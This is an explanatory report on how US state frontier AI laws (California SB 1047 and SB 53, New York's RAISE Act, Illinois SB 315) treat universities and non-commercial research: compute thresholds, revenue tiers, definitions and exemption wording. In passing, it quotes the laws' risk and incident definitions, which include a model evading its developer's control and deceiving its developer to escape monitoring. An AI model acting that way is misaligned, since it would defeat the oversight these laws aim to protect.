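# Academic and non-commercial research exemptions in US state frontier AI laws

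## What frontier AI laws require and how a research body can fall outside them

A frontier AI law places safety and disclosure duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which legislators identify mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. Three US states have one. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. California's governor had vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

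Only a few companies may currently meet the thresholds in these laws, but the number could rise quickly by 2030, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Universities and nonprofit institutes also train AI models. New York's law explicitly exempts academic research, but the California and Illinois laws do not, so whether they apply to a research body depends on their general thresholds and definitions.

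### The harms in view

The three laws share, almost word for word, a definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few things:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
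- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form. It also does not cover biased hiring tools or invasions of privacy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and industry schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the European Union's rules also cover rights violations, environmental harm and disruption of infrastructure.

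The American definition does not depend on who built the model or why. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous whether a company or a university trained it, and much of the disagreement over academic exemptions starts from this fact.

### Training, computing power and the 10^26 line

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, to improve its outputs. Each adjustment takes many arithmetic operations, and the total is a rough measure of the model's scale. All three laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, counted cumulatively regardless of speed. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. CSIS traces the US practice of using a high computing threshold to President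 Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Each law covers only "foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that learn from broad data and that developers can adapt to many different tasks. A scientific model that only predicts weather or protein structures would probably not qualify, however much computing it used.

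The count includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) as well as the original run. Academic groups often start from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and modify, instead of training from scratch. In California and New York, a laboratory that fine-tunes a model already above the threshold does not seem to become a frontier developer by doing so, because the definition depends on how much computing the laboratory itself "has used, or intends to use". The Illinois wording is less explicit on this point.

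Some bills have added a second measure, compute cost, which is the price of the computing used to train a model, calculated at market rates for rented cloud computing. SB 1047 combined cost with computing power, as did the version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in compute costs, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains. The price of a given amount of computing tends to fall over time, so a fixed cost threshold comes to allow more operations. Because cost is calculated at market rates, a university using donated or publicly funded machines cannot treat its computing as free. None of the three laws enacted so far uses compute cost.

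### What developers have to do

The laws mostly require disclosure. No state agency tests a model or approves its release. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Transparency mandates have also proved possible to pass. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, including SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, while bills closer to existing industry practice became law.

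Duties come in two tiers. A frontier developer is any person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, regardless of revenue. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. These disclosures don't require safety testing. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

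Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but only 24 hours in all three states if lives are in imminent danger. Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

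The most demanding duty, which applies only to large frontier developers, is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. This document describes how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including how it secures unreleased weights and manages models that only its own staff use. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit.

In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large frontier developers. A small nonprofit that crossed the computing threshold would still have duties under these laws, but it would not face these penalties for violating them.

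### Three routes out of coverage

The most visible way for a research body to fall outside a frontier AI law is a named exemption. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the rewritten version that will take effect, does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they engage in academic research on AI models. A Columbia University laboratory that trained a frontier model purely for research would therefore have no obligations under the act. The same section exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing for research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's law has no equivalent.

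A research body can also avoid some or all of the requirements by staying below a threshold. A university whose model took 10^25 operations to train is outside all three laws because it has not trained a frontier model. Staying below the revenue threshold removes only some duties. A nonprofit with $40 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report but does not need a framework. The revenue threshold helps small institutes more than big universities, because it is not limited to income from AI and a major research university can pass $500 million on tuition, grants and hospital fees alone.

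The remaining route is through the laws' definitions. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party primarily for research, development or evaluation. An Illinois laboratory that shared a frontier model with another university for study would therefore not owe a transparency report for doing so. California and New York also exclude sharing for development or evaluation, but their laws omit the word "researching". Posting a model's weights for anyone to download is harder to fit within any of these exclusions, because deploying a model means making it available for use, modification or copying, even for free.

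The definition of "person" may also exclude some public universities. New York and Illinois list individuals, companies, corporations and similar bodies, ending with "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" suggests that everything on the list is nongovernmental, so a university that is an arm of the state may not be a regulated person. But a public university can also be legally a corporation, and corporations are on the list. The question is unresolved, and neither law has taken effect.

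### Exempting an institution, an activity or a model

These routes depend variously on the developer, the model and the work. Empire AI's exemption applies whatever the consortium does, but by its terms it does not cover a company that uses the consortium's computers. The 10^26 threshold applies to the model, so a start-up and a university with identical models below it are in the same position. New York's clause for universities covers only accredited colleges in the state, and only their academic research.

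Whether an exemption covers an institution or an activity matters when a project changes. If a New York university trained a frontier model for research and later sold access to it, an exemption for the institution would continue to apply, but one for the activity would lapse for the commercial part. Someone would then have to decide where research ended, which is hard when a company funds the laboratory or when the university publishes the weights for everyone, not only researchers. A computing threshold avoids this question, but it applies regardless of purpose.

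Suppose the university transfers the finished model to a spin-off company. The company is not a college, so it cannot claim the exemption. But the duties fall on the person who trained the model, so unless the company does a great deal of further training, it could argue that it is not a frontier developer either. A model above the threshold might then reach the market with nobody clearly responsible for a transparency report. An exemption based on how the model is used would close this gap more reliably than one based on who trained it.

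### Where the bills stand in December 2026

New York's dates need explaining because the governor signed the bill on condition of a chapter amendment, a second bill that rewrites the newly signed law on terms the governor and legislature have agreed. The law firm Wiley gives the sequence of events in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's law has a staggered start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

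| Bill | Main dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Never became law |
| California SB 53 | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Legislature passed it in June 2025; Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and the chapter amendment on 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
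| Illinois SB 315 | Governor signed it on 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin 1 January 2028 |

The federal government may still override, or preempt, all three laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. On 20 March 2026, the White House issued recommendations to Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Neither document is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted on 29 November, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, maintains that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The Commerce Department also missed its deadline to identify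 the state laws it considers onerous, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, is the more serious threat to the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the kind of statute the bill's preemption clause targets. On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. For universities, the bill's own coverage matters as much as its effect on state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold but applies its stricter tiers only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years,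 which would exclude a university with high revenue and a modest AI budget. Its definitions contain no academic exemption. If Congress passed this version, a New York university that trained and deployed a frontier model could have to produce a federal transparency report even though the state requires none.

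## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over its effect on universities

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It would have gone further than later disclosure laws by requiring developers to take safety precautions before training and banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. By August, several well-known academics were warning that it would cripple university research. Other academics, including a professor at Berkeley, supported the bill.

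Critics claimed that the bill would regulate universities as developers and that it would stop companies from releasing the open-weight models that university laboratories study and build on. They often did not distinguish between the two claims. The bill's text gives little support to the first. The second has a firmer basis, but it cannot be checked against experience because the bill never took effect.

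The bill's text also kept changing. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions between February and September 2024, so an objection that was valid in the spring could be out of date by the summer.

### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the final form that went to the governor, applied to "covered models". A model could qualify in either of two ways:

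- its training took more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million;
- a developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a compute cost above $10 million.

The developer estimated the compute cost itself, as of the start of the run.

The cost test could affect whether the bill covered an original training run. On the chip in the earlier example, 10^26 operations take about 28 million hours, which cost $100 million at $3.60 an hour but only about $56 million at $2 an hour. At the lower price, a developer could reach 1.8 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. For fine-tuning, the operation count would usually have decided coverage, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $17 million even at $2 an hour, which is above the cost threshold for fine-tuning.

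From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation counts every year, but it could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, pointed out that if a dangerous model came to cost less than $100 million to train, only new legislation could bring it within the bill. As training costs fell, the bill would therefore have become less likely to cover a university.

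Wiener's original version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) was broader. It had no cost test, and it also covered models likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because training methods improve, a university might have matched that performance a few years later with much less computing and become a regulated developer. The Legislature's 5 June text dropped the performance test and added the $100 million cost threshold. University laboratories had more reason to worry before that change, but the most prominent academic objections came in August.

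| Version | Models covered | Exemption for models shown to lack hazardous capabilities | Clause on free or discounted computing for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, 7 February | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Yes | No |
| Amended, 20 March | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Yes | Yes |
| Amended, 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Yes | Yes |
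| Committee proposal, 18 June | As on 5 June, plus fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | No | Yes |
| Final | As in the committee proposal, but fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | No | No |

### What the successive texts offered to researchers

The introduced bill, the June text and the final bill all lacked an exemption from the safety duties for universities, nonprofits or non-commercial research. The legislative findings did praise California's "remarkable public and private universities" and call for academic researchers to have access to computing. The final bill also reserved two of the nine seats on a new Board of Frontier Models for academics with expertise in AI.

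One clause did mention academic and non-commercial research, in a part of the bill unrelated to safety testing. The introduced version required operators of very large computing clusters to publish a uniform price schedule and not to discriminate unlawfully in granting access. Read strictly, this requirement might have stopped a cloud company from offering a university discounted computing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which analyses the 20 March version, describes a new exception. In the California Legislature's 8 April text, the exception allows operators to offer "free, discounted, or preferential access" to "public entities, academic institutions, or for noncommercial research purposes".

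The wording combined two of the approaches to exemption described earlier. Public entities and academic institutions qualified regardless of how they used the computing, while anyone else, including a company, could qualify based on the purpose of the work. But the clause only permitted a discount, so a university that used discounted computing to train a covered model would have owed the same safety duties as a company paying full price.

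The universities' exception to the uniform pricing rule was still in the bill at the June committee hearing. The final text has neither the exception nor the rule, and its section numbers jump from 22604 to 22606, so legislators must have cut the section in one of the amendments between 20 June and 22 August. Universities lost nothing, because they needed the exception only if the pricing rule applied.

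In June, the bill lost a more useful provision, which the 5 June text called a "limited duty exemption". It would have let a developer avoid most duties by determining that its model had no hazardous capabilities. A developer could claim the exemption before training if the model would be no more capable than a smaller model that plainly lacked such capabilities. The exemption was open to everyone, but it was particularly valuable for science because SB 1047 covered all AI models, not just general-purpose ones. A university that built an enormous weather model might have qualified easily. Under the final text, the same model would have been subject to all the duties if it passed both thresholds.

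The committee gave two reasons for removing the exemption. First, the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers could not test a model before it existed, so they could not know in advance whether they qualified. Second, the committee considered it illogical to presume that models above the threshold were risky and then exempt some of them entirely. Wiener accepted the change at the hearing, as CalMatters' transcript shows. The second reason would apply even more strongly to a university exemption, because it would exempt models without any evidence of what they could do.

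### Duties before training and duties before use

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for "critical harms" and when it would order a shutdown. These harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general.

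More duties applied before the developer released the model to the public or used it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance. The developer had to:

- assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm;
- keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests;
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place;
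- take reasonable care to ensure that others could trace the model's actions, and any resulting harm, back to the model.

If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model at all.

Under SB 1047, a private university that trained a covered model, kept it on its own machines and only tested it for flaws would have had to meet the bill's requirements for the period before training. It would also have had to meet some continuing requirements, including a yearly independent audit from 2026 and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. It would not have had to complete the assessment required before use.

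If the university's chemists had used the same model to search for new catalysts, the assessment, the safeguards and the ban on unreasonable risk would all have applied, even though nobody outside the university could reach the model. That use is neither training nor evaluation. Within 30 days, the university would also have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or "a more senior corporate officer", wording evidently meant for companies.

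The bill's rules on internal use became stricter for non-commercial research as it moved through the legislature. In the 5 June text, the equivalent duties began only with "commercial, public, or widespread use", which would probably not have included the chemists' work. The committee's amendments extended the assessment to a developer's own use of its model, and the final text extended the ban as well. There are good reasons to regulate internal use, since a model can escape or do damage without a public release.

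Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought penalties for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A university that trained a model with $150 million of donated computing could therefore have faced a first penalty of up to $15 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction or damages.

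### What the academic critics argued

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-director of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, made the best-known academic case against the bill. In an article for *Fortune* on 6 August 2024, she argued that it would penalize developers for what other people did with their models, discourage open-source development and badly damage academic research. Much of her argument was that universities have far less data and computing power than the large companies, so their students learn by studying models that companies release. She feared that developers would stop building on shared models if the law required a "kill switch" in them.

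Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at several University of California campuses, including Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles and Riverside, joined researchers elsewhere in signing a statement opposing the bill. They too worried that companies would release fewer open models for them to study.

Two senior members of Congress from California joined the critics. Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose wrote to Wiener on 7 August that she supported protection against demonstrable risks, but that his bill would create unnecessary risks for the public and the state's economy. On 16 August Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called for legislation that would let "small entrepreneurs and academia" dominate AI instead of big technology companies. This was a weak argument about universities, since she named no duty the bill would impose on them. Li and the University of California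 researchers argued more specifically that the bill would affect universities indirectly, through its effects on companies.

### Whether the bill would have regulated universities directly

SB 1047 could, in principle, have applied to universities. A private university such as Stanford was clearly a "person" under the bill. Public universities were less certain, because the definition had the same "nongovernmental" wording as those in New York and Illinois. The University of California might have argued that this wording excluded it, but under the state constitution the university is run by a corporation, the Regents, and the definition covered corporations. The definition also included any "group of persons acting in concert", so several universities could not have avoided the thresholds by splitting one training run among themselves.

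The thresholds would have kept almost all academic work outside the bill. According to the June committee analysis, 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing used for any existing model. To be covered, a university would also have had to use $100 million worth of computing in a single training run. Fine-tuning is much more common in universities, but a laboratory that adapted a covered model with $200,000 worth of computing would not have become a developer. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the law did not apply to anyone below the $100 million and $10 million thresholds, apart from some whistleblower protections and the rules for operators of very large computing clusters.

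Either of those exceptions could have affected a university that never trained a covered model. The ban on silencing whistleblowers applied to developers and their contractors, so a university laboratory that tested models under contract to an AI company might have had to let its staff report safety concerns to the state, a requirement that would hardly have hindered research.

The rules for computing clusters were more demanding. They would have applied to any operator whose machines could perform a combined 10^20 operations or more a second, which would take about 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to verify the customer's identity, ask about its plans, keep records for seven years and be able to shut off the machines the customer was using. The bill did not exempt clusters that served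 only researchers, so a public computing consortium of that size would have had to follow these rules.

The claim that SB 1047 would have regulated ordinary academic research is therefore wrong. A more accurate criticism would have been that the bill made no exception for a university that trained a covered model, and that its rules on internal use would have suited such a university poorly. In 2024, there was little prospect of a university training such a model.

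### Whether universities would have lost open-weight models

The claim about the kill switch is the weakest part of this argument. The introduced bill defined a full shutdown to include every copy of a model in anyone's possession, which could well have alarmed someone planning to build on a downloaded model. The 5 June text limited this to machines controlled by the original developer or a cluster operator. The committee then narrowed it again, so that developers did not have to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control, and unmodified copies counted as derivatives. The developer's shutdown duty would therefore not have covered a model that a university had downloaded to its own server. The committee said plainly that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch, seven weeks before Li's article appeared.

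The developer's responsibility for what happened after release was a more serious problem. Before publishing a covered model's weights, a company would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, and it could not have published them if an unreasonable risk remained. Its testing procedure had to cover "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include removing a model's safeguards. Anyone who downloads the weights can attempt that, and the company cannot take the weights back, whereas a company that offers a model only through its own website can block a dangerous user or repair a fault. A company considering an open release would therefore have had to judge in advance the risk of every version that others might make.

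The committee itself doubted that companies could guarantee the safety of modified models. Under its proposal, the original developer remained responsible for modified versions until someone else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing needed for a covered model. Yet OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), can begin to alter a model's behavior. The committee compared this with leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. It wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across such a range, and it left the problem to future regulations.

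Later amendments eased the burden somewhat. Legislators replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, a familiar standard in negligence law. The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's conduct neither caused nor materially enabled.

The final definition of a derivative also had an odd gap. It included a copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded a copy that someone fine-tuned for $50,000, unless that person also combined it with other software. A company could have argued that it was not responsible for such copies, but relying on this would have been unwise because its testing still had to consider modifications of every kind.

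Universities would probably have lost nothing at first. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest open-weight models available in the summer of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well below the bill's threshold, so researchers could have kept using it and every smaller model. But if companies had stopped releasing the weights of later models above the threshold, academics would have fallen further behind the most important models. Research that requires access to the weights, such as work on a model's internal calculations, would have suffered more than research that needs only a model's answers.

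Whether companies would have stopped releasing their model weights is uncertain. A court might have decided that a well-tested open model met the standard of reasonable care, and a company might have withheld its weights for commercial reasons regardless of the law. But the mechanism the academics described was real, and the bill's thresholds did not remove it, because a university that spends far less than $100 million on training can still depend on models from a company that spends more.

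### The supporters' replies and the amendments

Senator Scott Wiener argued that the bill required little that was new. When the Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, his office issued a press release calling it a "light touch" measure that turned the largest companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. He also presented it as good for researchers. In his statement for the June hearing, he wrote that CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster, would let startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems.

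These are reasonable answers to the charge that the bill would burden universities directly, but they are less convincing on open-weight models. A company can revise a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient, but it could not have revised a ban enforceable by the attorney general. Access to public computing would not have replaced the missing weights either, unless researchers had enough of it to train comparable models.

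Academics were also divided. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, published a reply to Li urging that the bill become law, though he thought much more regulation was necessary. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, supported it in an August letter with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. They described the bill as the bare minimum for effective regulation. They noted that developers would not need a license or a regulator's permission to train a model and would assess the risks themselves. The letter dealt mainly with the danger of powerful models and the modest demands on companies, and did not settle what would happen to open releases.

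Between the June hearing and the final vote, legislators made several concessions, including dropping a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and no longer requiring developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The AI company Anthropic had asked for some of the changes that summer. Another amendment made the bill stricter, so that compulsory outside audits would have begun in 2026 instead of 2028.

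The concession most relevant to universities was the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. At 2024 prices it would have changed little, because 3 × 10^25 operations already cost more than that unless a chip rented for less than about $1.20 an hour. But a laboratory spending less than $10 million could have checked its budget instead of counting operations, and it would have stayed outside the definition of a developer even if the state agency had later lowered the operation count. No amendment exempted academic research. An exemption would not have addressed the critics' main concern, because companies would still have had the same reasons to withhold their weights. It would only have freed universities from duties that few of them were likely to owe.

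### What Newsom's veto message said

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. His veto message focused on the bill's scope. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

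Newsom's veto message mentioned academia only in passing. He credited the state's research and education institutions as one reason for its lead in AI and promised to work with academics on a better approach. He did not say that SB 1047 would burden universities or deprive them of open-weight models, nor did he ask for an exemption. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the academic objections succeeded, though they may have had some influence in private.

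The reasoning in Governor Newsom's veto message could have led to a law that was harder on universities. A biology department cannot easily afford $100 million of computing, but it can train a small, specialized model that works with dangerous pathogens. If California had regulated models by their risk regardless of size, as the message seemed to favor, the law might have covered many more academic laboratories.

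Newsom also announced that he would consult outside experts on what to do next. They included Li's institute at Stanford, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill. Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year, keeping the 10^26 threshold but dropping the ban on releasing dangerous models.

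## New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025

The RAISE Act shared much of SB 1047's design, including a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Its main duties fell on "large developers", and from the start the bill excluded colleges and universities doing academic research from that category. The chapter amendment of March 2026 replaced this text but kept an exemption for academic research.

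Two New York City Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the bill. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the Assembly version to 5 March 2025. The Senate version, S6953, followed on 27 March. Legislators amended it twice, on 3 June according to FastDemocracy's *S 6953* and on 9 June according to Plural Policy's *S 6953*. Both houses passed the final version, S6953-B, on 12 June. The amendments cut a good deal from the bill but did not change the sentence exempting universities.

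| Provision | S6953, March | S6953-A, 3 June | S6953-B, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities doing academic research are not large developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety protocol before a developer's first large training run | Publish it and send it to the attorney general | Send it to the state's homeland security division | Not required |
| Computing that counts toward compute cost | Computing used in training | Computing used in training | Final training run only |
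| Distilled models that count as frontier models | All | All | Those costing more than $5 million |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |

### Who counted as a large developer

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a large developer as a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on compute to train such models. A frontier model was any kind of AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a smaller model distilled from one. A giant weather model could therefore qualify, as under SB 1047. The bill had no revenue test, so a nonprofit institute with $40 million in revenue would have owed the same duties as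 Google if it had trained a frontier model.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and publish a safety and security protocol, keep records of its tests and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through crimes that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. The university chemists in the SB 1047 example, who used a model to search for catalysts, would also have been deploying it under the New York bill, but there they could have claimed the exemption.

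Because the bill based compute cost on market prices, donated computing probably counted toward the thresholds. Suppose a company gave an independent institute 60 million hours on the chip in the earlier example, when cloud companies charged $2.50 an hour. The institute would have paid nothing, but it would have passed both thresholds, with a compute cost of $150 million and 2.2 × 10^26 operations.

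The institute's lawyers could have contested this, because the definition referred to "the cost incurred to pay for compute" and a large developer had to have "spent" its $100 million, and neither phrase suits a gift. But the drafters had little reason to specify market prices if only the amount actually paid mattered. On the lawyers' reading, a company that trained on its own chips might also have claimed that the run cost it nothing.

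Counting only the final training run was more helpful to developers with small budgets. If a laboratory paid $2.50 an hour for 30 million hours of failed attempts and 35 million hours for the final run, its compute cost would be $87.5 million under the June text. Under the March text, it could have been $162.5 million.

The rule on distilled models was less of a threat to ordinary university laboratories than it looked. Distillation means using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, and academic groups often use it because it is cheap. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* explains that the smaller model was also a "frontier model" under the bill, and gives OpenAI's o3-mini as an example of the kind of model developers make this way. A university laboratory that spent $6 million distilling a company's flagship model could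 therefore have produced a frontier model. But the university would not have become a large developer, because the company's spending on the original model did not count toward the university's total. It would have needed 17 such projects to pass the $100 million threshold. A $200,000 project would not have produced a frontier model under the June text.

### "Accredited colleges and universities"

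The exemption was a single sentence in the definition of a large developer, which excluded accredited colleges and universities "to the extent that such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research".

Accreditation is a periodic review, usually by a private agency, of whether an institution meets standards in areas such as teaching and finances. American colleges generally need it before their students can receive federal aid. The bill did not define the term or list acceptable agencies, which would seldom have mattered for an American university but could have left a foreign one unsure whether it qualified. Accreditation shows that a college is real, but accreditors don't check whether it can protect a model's weights or test the model for dangerous abilities.

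For-profit colleges and colleges outside New York could qualify for the exemption. The bill applied to any model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so it could have applied to Stanford if Stanford offered a model to New Yorkers. Stanford's academic research would then have been exempt on the same terms as Columbia's. The 2026 wording of the exemption covers only institutions in the state.

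Independent nonprofit laboratories were not exempt. The Flatiron Institute in Manhattan, where the Simons Foundation employs scientists to do computational research, is not a college. If it had trained a frontier model to study galaxies, it would have had to meet every requirement in the bill, while New York University would have been exempt if it had trained the same model for the same purpose. A research foundation or hospital that is legally separate from its university might not have been exempt either.

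The bill also did not name Empire AI, the state-backed computing consortium. Its member universities could have claimed the exemption for their own research, but the consortium is not itself a college. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter against the March text signed by trade associations and policy groups, therefore incorrectly states that the bill exempted Empire AI. Only the 2026 text exempts it by name.

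### "To the extent that"

This phrase tied the exemption to an activity, so the same university could be exempt for one project and regulated for another. If the drafters had written "if" instead, a university might have argued that doing some academic research, as nearly all do, exempted everything else it did.

The exemption could also lapse, since it applied while a university was "engaging" in research. Suppose Columbia had spent $120 million on compute to train a model, studied it for a year and then decided to sell access to law firms. Before selling access, it would have needed a published protocol, safeguards and whatever test records it could reasonably keep, though its professors could have kept using the model for research without them.

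The wording is harder to apply to the $100 million spending total. Suppose Columbia had kept the $120 million model for research and spent another $6 million distilling it into a commercial tutoring service. If exempt research spending did not count toward the total, Columbia's total would have been $6 million and it would not have been a large developer. If the spending did count, the total would have been $126 million and the bill would have covered the tutoring service. The second reading is better because the exemption concerned the university's status, not its costs. But a university with an expensive research model and a cheap commercial version would have had good reason to argue for the first.

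### "Academic research"

The bill did not define "academic research". A physics department that trained a model, studied it and published the results would clearly have qualified. A university hospital that used the same model to read patients' scans probably would not have, and neither would a dean's office that used it to tutor undergraduates. Patient care and teaching can be non-commercial, but they are not research, so the exemption was narrower than one for all non-commercial work.

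Research that a company pays for is harder to classify. One possible test comes from federal export rules, which define "fundamental research" as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Under that test, a company-funded project would be academic if the professors were free to publish, but not if the company could keep the results secret. A court could instead have asked only whether faculty and students did the work, and then both projects would have qualified. The bill did not specify either test.

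The exemption might not have covered a model that a university and a company trained together, even if all the work was research. The bill's definition of a "person" included a "group of persons acting in concert", so the attorney general could have argued that the partnership was itself the developer, and a partnership is not an accredited university.

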